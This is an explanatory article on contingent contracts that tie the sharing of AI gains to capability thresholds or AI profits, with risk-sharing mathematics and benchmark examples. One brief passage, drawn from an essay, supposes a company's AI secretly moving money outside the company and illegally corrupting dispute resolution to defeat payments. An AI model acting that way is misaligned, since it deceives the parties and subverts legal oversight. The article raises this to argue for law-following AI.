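# Contingent contracts that tie the sharing of AI gains to capability milestones and AI output

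## What a contingent AI-sharing contract is

In a contingent contract, the parties agree in advance what each will pay or receive under each possible outcome. With home insurance, for example, the owner and the insurer agree on the premium and the payout before they know whether the house will be damaged. A contingent AI-sharing contract sets out how the parties will share the gains from artificial intelligence, depending on who first builds AI above a stated level of ability and how large the profits or output from AI become. Most such contracts are still proposals, some for companies and some for states, but AI companies have included a few milestone clauses in commercial deals.

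Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are both trying to build a system that can do the whole job of a research chemist, and each thinks it has about a 50% chance of getting there first. They agree that the first to have a system that passes a named test, run by an outside laboratory both have approved, will pay the other 10% of its yearly profit for the next fifteen years. If neither company's system ever passes, no payment is due. Three arbitrators settle any dispute.

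The agreement has four parts. The *parties* are those who may have to pay and those who may collect. Alder and Birch could each end up in either position, but payer and recipient need not be rivals. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms promise part of any enormous future profit to outside bodies that would spend it for the public good. The *trigger* is the observable event or measurement that makes a payment due, here the first pass on the test. The *payment schedule* is the rule that turns the outcome into an amount, here 10% of profit a year for fifteen years. The role of the *body that decides* is split here between the laboratory that marks the test and the arbitrators who hear complaints.

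Even this simplified version has gaps. If a third company passes the test first, Alder and Birch owe each other nothing, though both have lost. And if the winner spends everything it earns on new data centres, it may be able to report very little profit for years, so the loser's 10% share would be worth much less than it expected.

### Other ways to promise a share

Alder could pay Birch a sum today, which would leave nothing to enforce later. But the payment would not share out the later gains, and at even odds it is unclear which company should pay the other. The sum would probably also be too small to matter. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this point about individuals: if most wealth arrives later as a windfall, a deal staked in present wealth is tiny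 compared with that windfall.

Forethought notes that in most common-law countries, a person generally cannot sign over income expected from a contract that nobody has made yet. O'Keefe and colleagues, however, argue that American courts would hold a company to a promise to donate future profits. Alder and Birch's agreement looks more like this kind of promise to pay than the transfer of rights to income that Forethought describes.

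Unlike a flat payment, a promise to negotiate later covers future gains, but it doesn't set the amount to be shared. By the time the companies negotiate, one of them will be ahead, and the terms will favor that company. Forethought adds that if both sides know the date of the talks, they may race to be in the stronger position by then, and the original deal may collapse before that date. Still, postponing the terms sometimes allows a deal to be signed that would otherwise fail. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 included a provision for review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be to them.

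Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested an intermediate option in a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), an online summary of the same paper. The parties would write down only the general principles of the exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This could avoid some foolish terms, but the contract would then depend almost entirely on the body that interprets it. It therefore works only if the party that turns out to be ahead cannot choose or pressure that body.

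A general pledge to share usually specifies even less. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which leading AI researchers have endorsed, holds that the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity, but it doesn't specify who owes what to whom, or when. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth, specifies an amount but isn't binding. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds to charity when they sell their shares. The Founders Pledge is a small contingent contract, with the sale as its trigger and the percentage as its schedule.

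Without terms agreed in advance, whether gains are shared depends on what is convenient for the parties at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits mining uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

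### What the parties can see and what they can prove

An outcome is *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to whoever decides disputes. Economists who study contracts care about the difference because an arbitrator can order a payment only on facts that someone can prove.

Suppose an engineer leaves Alder for Birch and mentions that Alder's unreleased system already passes practice versions of the test by a wide margin. Managers at both companies now know this, but Alder has not entered the system for the official test. The practice scores are on Alder's servers and the engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement, so Birch has no evidence to show the arbitrators. Alder can use the system internally, profit from it, and put off the official test for as long as it likes.

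An outcome that both sides can see but neither can prove to a judge can still be useful in a contract. If the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, they can punish a breach themselves. Forethought describes such an arrangement for rival states, which would grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small breaches. It works only if each side can see the other's strength well enough, no single breach is decisive, and both sides are patient. Alder and Birch are in a race whose winner may soon stop needing the loser, so they are badly placed to rely on this arrangement, and proof matters more for them.

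Even facts that look easy to prove, such as a company's published and audited profit, may not stay that way. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on agreements that companies sign before advanced AI and perform after it, describes two ways a company's AI might undermine a payment based on profit. It might secretly earn money outside the company and pass it to the shareholders, which would make the payment wrong even though the company's accounts were accurate. It might also illegally corrupt the process that settles disputes. The essay proposes building AI systems that obey the law even when their owners would gain from a breach. This would help a good deal, but the other party would need some way to confirm that the systems obey the law.

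### Two families of trigger

A *capability trigger* depends on what an AI system can do, or on who first builds one that can do it. Examples include Alder and Birch's test and the former clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An *output trigger* depends on the size of the profit, revenue or economic output due to AI. Under the Windfall Clause, for example, large payments start only when a firm's annual profit passes about 1% of world economic output.

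Capability and output triggers suit different kinds of uncertainty. A capability trigger identifies a winner, so it fits a deal about how the gains are divided. An output trigger depends on how large the total gains are. Two parties might want one even if they expected to keep equal shares, because one of them is more averse to risk than the other.

The capability and output triggers also take effect at different times. A developer can pass a capability threshold before its system has earned anything, when it may still need investors, customers and a friendly government. It then has reasons to honour the debt but perhaps not much money to pay it. Under an output trigger, the money exists by definition, but by then the developer may be very hard to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that any firm owing large sums under their clause would be one of the most powerful agents in the world, and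 might use its wealth and technology to defeat enforcement.

Alder and Birch combine the two by using the test to determine who pays and profit to determine how much. This is a natural way to write the deal, so they need both a trustworthy tester and a trustworthy accountant.

### Why the date of signing matters

The two companies can agree because neither knows which of them will pay. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue more generally in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most actors would expect to gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the proceeds of advanced AI, because nobody is sure who will create it and, for most actors, each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. Suppose the companies instead considered the same terms a year later, when Alder was so far ahead that both put its chances at 95%. Alder would then be nineteen times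 as likely to pay as to collect, so signing would be close to making a gift.

O'Keefe and colleagues also expected that a firm would be less likely to sign on to their proposal once it had a clear prospect of enormous profits, because the promise would then cost it more in expectation. Forethought compares a firm in that position to a homeowner whose house has already been struck by lightning, and concludes that people will make these deals early or not at all.

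"Never" may be a little strong, since the opportunity shrinks gradually. A company with better odds of a windfall can still sign if it promises less than its rival, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest adjusting obligations in roughly this way. More awkwardly, their reasoning implies that a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, so the firms most willing to sign may be the least likely ever to pay.

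Signing early also has drawbacks. Cullen O'Keefe observes in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to agree in advance, but also makes the terms hard to write, since nobody knows what the transition will bring. People may also sell too cheaply what they do not yet understand. Forethought cites the vouchers that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each one a share of the national wealth. Most holders sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the assets.

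### How the idea developed

The idea began as a principle without a contract. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary from March 2015, Bostrom thought it good to begin collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. But few people yet saw the project as important, and a broad principle was perhaps as much as anyone could promote at that stage. The EA Forum's reference entry *Windfall Clause* credits the first suggestion of a windfall clause to the same page of the book as the principle.

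Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made the insurance argument two years later, along with one about fairness. They wrote that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk from it, so she should also receive some of the benefit if things go well. The fairness argument matters for the choice of parties to the contract, because insurance between rivals does not benefit her.

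*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the principle into something a company could sign. The full report, published in 2020, names a signatory and a recipient and includes a sample schedule. It describes the result as a contingent commitment because the main obligations arise only if the windfall does. This left open whether firms would want to join and whether they would believe one another's promises. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) addressed both problems with a model of competing developers.

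By 2026 the discussion had extended to deals between great powers. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while both are unsure which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The fixed division works as a contingent contract because whichever country pulls ahead has to give up what it could have seized. No court stands above the two states to decide disputes, and the possible substitutes, such as mutual inspection and enforcement by AI systems, are largely untested. Forethought's paper is fairly uncertain whether such a deal could hold, but more optimistic than not.

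Whoever the parties are, the contract raises two doubts. The first is whether anyone can check that the trigger has been met, since the party that knows best is also the one that would have to pay. The second is whether fixing the payment in advance makes the leader less inclined to renegotiate the terms once the result is known and its position has improved, or only gives the loser a better-documented grievance.

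## Why both sides can gain from fixing payments in advance

Alder and Birch can both gain from fixing the payment in advance, even though it creates no wealth and only moves money from one to the other. The same sum is worth more to a company that has just lost the race than to one that has just won it. Under the contract, each company gives up some money in the outcome where it would be rich and receives some in the outcome where it would be poor.

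### The condition for a deal

Write s for a possible outcome and p(s) for its probability. Without a contract, Alder would have wealth a(s) in outcome s and Birch would have b(s). The contract sets a payment t(s) from Alder to Birch for every outcome, and a negative t(s) means that Birch pays Alder. Each company also has a utility function, u for Alder and v for Birch, which turns an amount of wealth into a measure of how much the company values it. Alder gains from signing if

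Σ p(s) · u(a(s) − t(s)) > Σ p(s) · u(a(s))

and Birch gains if

Σ p(s) · v(b(s) + t(s)) > Σ p(s) · v(b(s)),

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Both conditions concern what the companies expect on the day they sign. Afterwards one of them will usually wish it hadn't.

Whether any payments satisfy both conditions depends largely on how the parties feel about risk. A *risk-averse* party values each extra unit of wealth less than the one before, while a *risk-neutral* party values every unit the same and so cares only about the average payoff. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse party, it is less than the gamble's average payoff.

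*The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964) treats any such contract as a bundle of simple claims that each pay one unit of money if a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. In these terms, Alder sells Birch claims that pay if Alder passes the test first, and buys claims that pay if Birch does.

The best bundles are *efficient*, meaning that no change to the payments would help one party without hurting the other. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied this problem for insurance companies that insure one another, and Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, restated the answer as a formula. If x(s) and y(s) are what Alder and Birch have after the payment, the deal is efficient when

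j · u′(x(s)) = k · v′(y(s)) in every outcome s.

Here u′ and v′ are the values of one more unit of wealth to Alder and to Birch, and j and k are positive constants that are the same in every outcome. In words, the value of an extra unit to Alder, relative to its value to Birch, has to be the same in every outcome. Suppose instead that an extra unit was worth twice as much to Alder as to Birch if Birch won, but the same to both if Alder won. At even odds, Alder could then promise Birch slightly more than one unit if Alder wins, in return for one unit if Birch wins, and both would be better off.

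*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) explains that Borch's result implies an efficient deal amounts to putting everything into one pot and dividing the total, regardless of who earned what. But different values of j and k give infinitely many efficient divisions, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which one to use. Borch found that companies trading at given market prices would not in general reach an efficient result, so they would have to negotiate. Two AI developers or two governments have to negotiate anyway, since there is no market price for what they are trading.

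### When the uncertainty is about who wins

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China in an example where each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Forethought assumes that each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

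Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Without a deal, its expected utility is p · log(10,000) + (1 − p) · log(1) = 4p. A guaranteed amount c has utility log(c), so it is as good as the gamble when log(c) = 4p. The United States' certainty equivalent is therefore 10^(4p), and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds, both are 100 units. An even split would guarantee each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

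The United States prefers an even split to the race as long as 10^(4p) is below 5,000, or p is below about 0.925. China's condition is the same with 1 − p in place of p, so p must also be above about 0.075. These two limits give Forethought's range of roughly 8% to 92%. Outside that range, the leader would rather race than take half, but both sides would still prefer some uneven split to racing.

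| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument about the weaker side, on the grounds that a guaranteed 20% of future power is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. With Forethought's numbers, the 20% chance is worth about as much as 6 guaranteed units, while the guaranteed 20% share is 2,000 units.

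Each side's share is fixed, but the payment still depends on who wins. If the United States wins, it pays China about 5,000 units, and if China wins, the United States receives about 5,000. HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* gives the simplest example, in which one of two people will own everything and each promises in advance to split it equally. The total is the same whoever wins, so two risk-averse people who agree on the odds can eliminate all their risk.

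This calculation gives no reason to prefer an even split. At even odds, both powers would prefer any division between 1% and 99% to the race, and all of those divisions are efficient. The powers would therefore have a lot to bargain over, and each might hold out for a larger share.

Forethought also argues that waiting shrinks the expected amount left over to divide. If both powers reason well from the same information, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted for it. Suppose the American chance is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% next year, with equal probability. The amount left over to divide is 8,409 units today. Next year it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. A deal signed next year is itself a gamble because its terms depend on that year's news, so two risk-averse powers would do better to sign now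 for the average of those terms.

The leader might still hold out, because its position improves on average relative to the other side's. Forethought argues that the trailing power can offer the leader a larger share of the surplus for signing now. This would work if the two sides bargained without friction and agreed on the odds, but a government convinced that its lead is growing would see little reason to accept.

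### When the uncertainty is about how much there is

Now suppose that Alder and Birch expect to do equally well but don't know how large the market will be. Each has an even chance of ending up with 50 or 5,000. They can still gain from fixing payments in advance if they feel differently about risk. Suppose Alder has logarithmic utility and Birch is risk-neutral, perhaps because its owners hold many other investments.

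Birch agrees to pay Alder 30 in the poor outcome, and Alder agrees to pay Birch an amount y in the rich one. Birch gains on average if y is more than 30. Alder gains if the product of its two possible amounts rises, because the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product. That product is 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 without the deal and 80 × (5,000 − y) with it, so Alder gains if y is below 1,875. Both companies therefore gain for any y between 30 and 1,875. If they settle on 1,000, Alder's certainty equivalent rises from 500 to about 566, and Birch's average rises from 2,525 to 3,010.

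This is ordinary insurance, with Birch as the insurer. Forethought gives a similar but smaller example, with shares of 10 or 100. The insurer pays 8 in the poor outcome and collects 30 in the rich one. This raises the insurer's average from 55 to 66 and the other party's certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5.

Borch pointed out that in an efficient deal a risk-neutral party carries all the risk. If Birch carried all the risk, Alder would have the same amount in both outcomes, and it would accept no less than 500, its certainty equivalent without a deal. But in the poor outcome the two companies have only 100 between them. Birch would need to pay Alder at least 450, and it has only 50. If Birch handed over all 50, Alder would have 100, and it would pay at most 2,500 in the rich outcome for that protection.

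So a company that depends on AI is badly placed to insure another one against AI disappointing. An insurer with wealth elsewhere would do better. A government insurer might be able to spread a loss over so many taxpayers that each one barely notices, but the argument for this, which HET Website traces to work by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind in 1970, assumes an economy with no risk that hits everyone at once, and AI could easily be such a risk.

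Attitudes to risk also determine which payment schedules are efficient. If both companies had logarithmic utility, Borch's formula would give each a fixed percentage of the total, however large it was and whoever had earned it. Borch notes that linear rules, a percentage plus or minus a fixed sum, are efficient only if the parties' utility functions all belong to one of two families. A flat 10% of profit is easy to write down, but Alder and Birch could probably find a schedule that suited both better.

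### Do the parties need to agree on the odds?

The examples so far gave both parties the same probabilities, but parties that disagree considerably can still both prefer a deal. If losing the race is worth 0 to a power and winning it is worth 1, a half share is worth some value h in between. The power prefers an even split if h exceeds its estimate of its own chance of winning. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, h is about 0.925. Two powers that each put their own chance at 80% can't both be right, but both would sign. If each put it at 95%, neither would sign, because each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units.

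Estimates of China's chances of overtaking the United States in AI vary widely. Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that a Chinese firm had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, according to Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might still be widening, according to ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. By September, Chan and Castillo (2026) were reporting in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China appeared to be erasing the American lead, which one specialist called "narrow and fragile". In a June 2026 poll of American adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the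 United States was, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*.

These figures suggest that neither side has good grounds for putting its chances of a decisive strategic advantage at 95%, though none of them is an estimate of that probability. Such an advantage is a far more extreme outcome than having the better model.

Disagreement also changes which deals are efficient. If each side thinks it is the likelier winner, each will want to keep more when it wins. In HET Website's example, the winner keeps three quarters and pays one quarter. Part of such a deal is a bet, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that bets shouldn't count as mutual gains in the ordinary way. When people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken, whereas people who trade because their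 tastes differ can both be right. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require that the deal be attractive to everyone under some single set of odds. Forethought's even split passes this test easily, since any p between 0.08 and 0.92 makes it attractive to both sides.

Some proposals deliberately rely on disagreement. The commenter OscarD, responding to Forethought and finm, suggested that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence and let it work out what is good. Each government presumably believes that fair reflection would vindicate its own values, so each would expect to do well. The no-betting test should make people suspicious of that extra optimism, because the two governments can't both be vindicated. But Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities,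 which probably describes most people thinking about advanced AI.

### How much better is half than nothing?

The gain in the "who wins" case comes entirely from risk aversion, and logarithmic utility implies a lot of it. If utility is instead the square root of resources, as in another Forethought example, the value h of a half share drops from 0.925 to about 0.70, and both powers would accept an even split only when p is between about 0.30 and 0.70. If Lin's 20% were China's chance of winning the whole race, the United States would accept half under logarithmic utility but demand at least 64% under square-root utility. Under risk neutrality, h is 0.5 and there is no gain.

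A government might also want to be ahead for its own sake, so parity could feel like a loss and h could be lower still. The current American administration says it wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public largely agrees. Other polls show less enthusiasm. EMARKETER reports that 43% of adults call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and Pew Research Center (2026) found a split between Republicans (54%) and Democrats (34%). The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that in 2023 two thirds of Americans preferred a shared role in world leadership generally and 22% wanted a dominant one, while the Chinese public was more divided.

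These surveys measured whether people want to lead, but not whether they would accept an even chance of losing nearly everything to do so. Someone can badly want first place and still refuse that gamble, so the surveys are a poor measure of h, and official rhetoric is no better.

The gain also depends on how much the loser gets. If AI spread widely enough that the losing power ended up with 1,000 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalent at even odds would rise from 100 to about 3,160, so a deal would still help, but by much less.

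### Outcomes nobody wrote down

The formal condition sums over every outcome, so the parties need a list of outcomes. According to HET Website, everyone must know which outcomes can occur and which ones the contract covers. Ordinary markets fall well short of this. Townsend notes in *On the Optimality of Forward Markets* that many economists have remarked on how few markets there are for claims on particular outcomes.

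Borch's result helps a little, because in an efficient deal what each party ends up with depends only on the total, not on its source. Two powers that agree to divide "all future resources" don't have to predict which technology will produce them. But they do have to know what will count as a resource and whether anyone will be able to transfer it. Forethought describes how nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum in the early twentieth century, and how people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction later raised more than $600 million. Governments might auction the resources that AI makes valuable, give them out equally, or forbid anyone to trade them. If they forbid trade, a promise to transfer a share would be worth nothing.

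### Deciding too soon

Even a complete list would not guarantee that the parties understood what they were signing. Forethought treats this as the main objection to early deals. The worry is that people will later realise their reasoning was bad from the start, which is different from the regret that anyone buying insurance accepts as a possibility. Someone might sell a claim on future resources because they can't imagine needing more than they have, and then discover many things they would have wanted to do with those resources. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, they may have no way to earn the wealth back. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Forethought and finm, guessed that wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper.

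Forethought proposes several safeguards. One is a test of understanding that people must pass before they sign, although it would be hard to agree on what the test should measure. Another is a rule for voiding deals that were clearly misconceived given what the parties could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but bad judgement alone isn't enough, so the new rule would have to go further. The parties might name a future AI model to decide whether to void a deal. But a broad voiding rule would give whoever ends up owing money a strong reason to argue that the deal was a mistake from the start.

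A cap on what anyone may stake looks like the most robust safeguard, and Forethought suggests 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. A cap limits the damage from a bad decision, and it gives up little of the benefit when the parties are very risk-averse. If the winner of the race between the two powers pays 10%, it keeps 9,000 units and the loser has about 1,000. At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is about 3,000, compared with 100 for the race and 5,000 for an even split. The smaller payment is also easier for the leading power to accept. With logarithmic utility, a power with a 98% chance of winning would still sign.

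## Writing a capability threshold and the payments attached to it

Alder and Birch have a named test and a payment of 10% of profit. To turn these into a contract, they have to describe the threshold precisely enough that two strangers running the test a year later would reach the same answer. They also need a payment schedule that gives neither company a reason to avoid the threshold or to claim it too soon. They can define the threshold in five main ways: in words, by a benchmark score, by the length of task a system can complete, by AI's share of research work, or by the computing power used in training.

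### Definitions in words

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well a system performs most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a million worked examples to learn bookkeeping might one day meet OpenAI's definition but would fail ARC Prize's.

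The difference mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which built the test, called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. If Alder had owed Birch money on the arrival of "AGI", each side could have found a credible expert to testify for it.

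A verbal definition therefore has to specify which occupations count, how large a share is "most", which humans the system must beat, and whether it must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Alder and Birch's "whole job of a research chemist" leaves open whether the job includes handling glassware. But verbal definitions can stay close to what the parties care about after a particular test has become too easy. They are probably most useful as a statement of purpose for arbitrators to consult when a more exact measure fails.

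### Benchmark scores

A benchmark seems much easier to write into a contract because it has a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of puzzle games that a system must work out without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. But a model's score also depends on its *harness*, the surrounding software that controls its memory and access to tools.

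ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard one, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the other, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

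The harness can even change which company is ahead. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, GPT-5.6 scores 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16%. But The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 when Sol ran on OpenAI's own harness. Each developer's own harness seems the better choice for a contract about sharing gains, because customers pay for the model together with its software. The parties would then need to limit what a harness may contain. Otherwise, one of them could build the test's solutions into its harness.

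They would need to fix several other things:

- **The problems.** ARC Prize has public games and a semi-private set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the first and 7.8% on the second under the official harness.
- **The number of attempts.** Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, or 13%, but they were not all the same six, so the two together solved eight, or 17%. Under a 15% threshold, the model passes or fails depending on whether the contract counts one attempt or two.
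- **The spending limit.** All six of GPT-6 Astra's runs on the standard harness cost more than $26,000, while four of its six runs on the other harness cost less than $20,000. A $20,000 cap would therefore have ruled out every standard run. The tester may also change its own rules. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation announced a spending cap for each game after one model exceeded its $10,000 testing limit.
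- **The date that counts.** Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 on its own harness, against an official 30.16%. Opus 5 went on the leaderboard in July, before GPT-6 Astra existed. If a contract accepted that run and dated the crossing by the model's release, Anthropic would have been first. If it counted the date of the test, OpenAI would have been.

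The threshold score is also hard to choose, because "human level" could mean different scores. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

### How quickly a threshold ages

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later a model scored 100%. These are some of the results from its leaderboard:

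| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the jump between July and September came from the change of harness, but even on the standard harness OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. If Alder and Birch had signed in March and set the threshold at 90%, thinking that this would take something close to AGI, the payment could have fallen due in September for a model that the test's designers do not call AGI.

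Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the mathematics test that GPT-5 Pro attempted, also rose close to the maximum. The best score was about 5% when the research organisation Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Epoch's revised version. Once several developers are near the top of a test, it can't show which of them is ahead. With 48 problems, a gap of two percentage points is a single problem.

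It seems safer for the parties to name one version of the test in the contract, give it an expiry date, and agree on how to choose a replacement before anyone has tested either company's system on it. If the contract instead follows whatever version is current, an outside organisation can change what the parties owe each other by publishing an update.

### The length of task a system can complete

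A measure with no maximum score should stay useful for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

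The contract has to specify the success rate, the tasks, and the people whose times set the scale. When METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The lack of long tasks makes the newest models' horizons especially hard to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

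A long horizon on test tasks does not imply an equally long one at work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. The same week, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The exact multiples are uncertain because he converts one capability index into METR's scale, but the gap is too large to ignore in a contract about economic gains.

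Much of the gap probably comes from tasks that nobody can grade automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Alder and Birch could include such tasks in their test, but they would then need human judges and a rule for resolving disagreements between them.

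### AI's share of research work

Some developers care most about when AI starts to speed up AI research, since the first company to reach this point may gain a growing lead over the rest. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's research work is a plausible cause.

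The policy shows how hard such a threshold would be to apply, even though it is not a payment contract. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR estimated a speed-up of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An arbitrator could honestly decide either way. The public would also struggle to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

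A phrase such as "AI doubles the speed of research" also has several meanings. Cotra reasons that progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to multiply the value of that labour by perhaps four to nine at first, and by about ten now that the easier discoveries have been made. A contract that says "double" without naming the quantity could describe two very different situations.

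Measuring how much of the work AI does is no easier. OpenAI sorts research into six phases, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents still rarely did high-level planning. Suppose AI does 10% of the work in the first two phases, choosing directions and designing approaches, and 80% in the other four. Its overall share is about 57% if all six phases count equally, but 45% if the first two make up half the total. The parties would have to agree on the weights before they could tell whether AI had passed 50%.

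Simpler counts tend to exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Staff surveys may not help much either. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

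### Training compute as a stand-in

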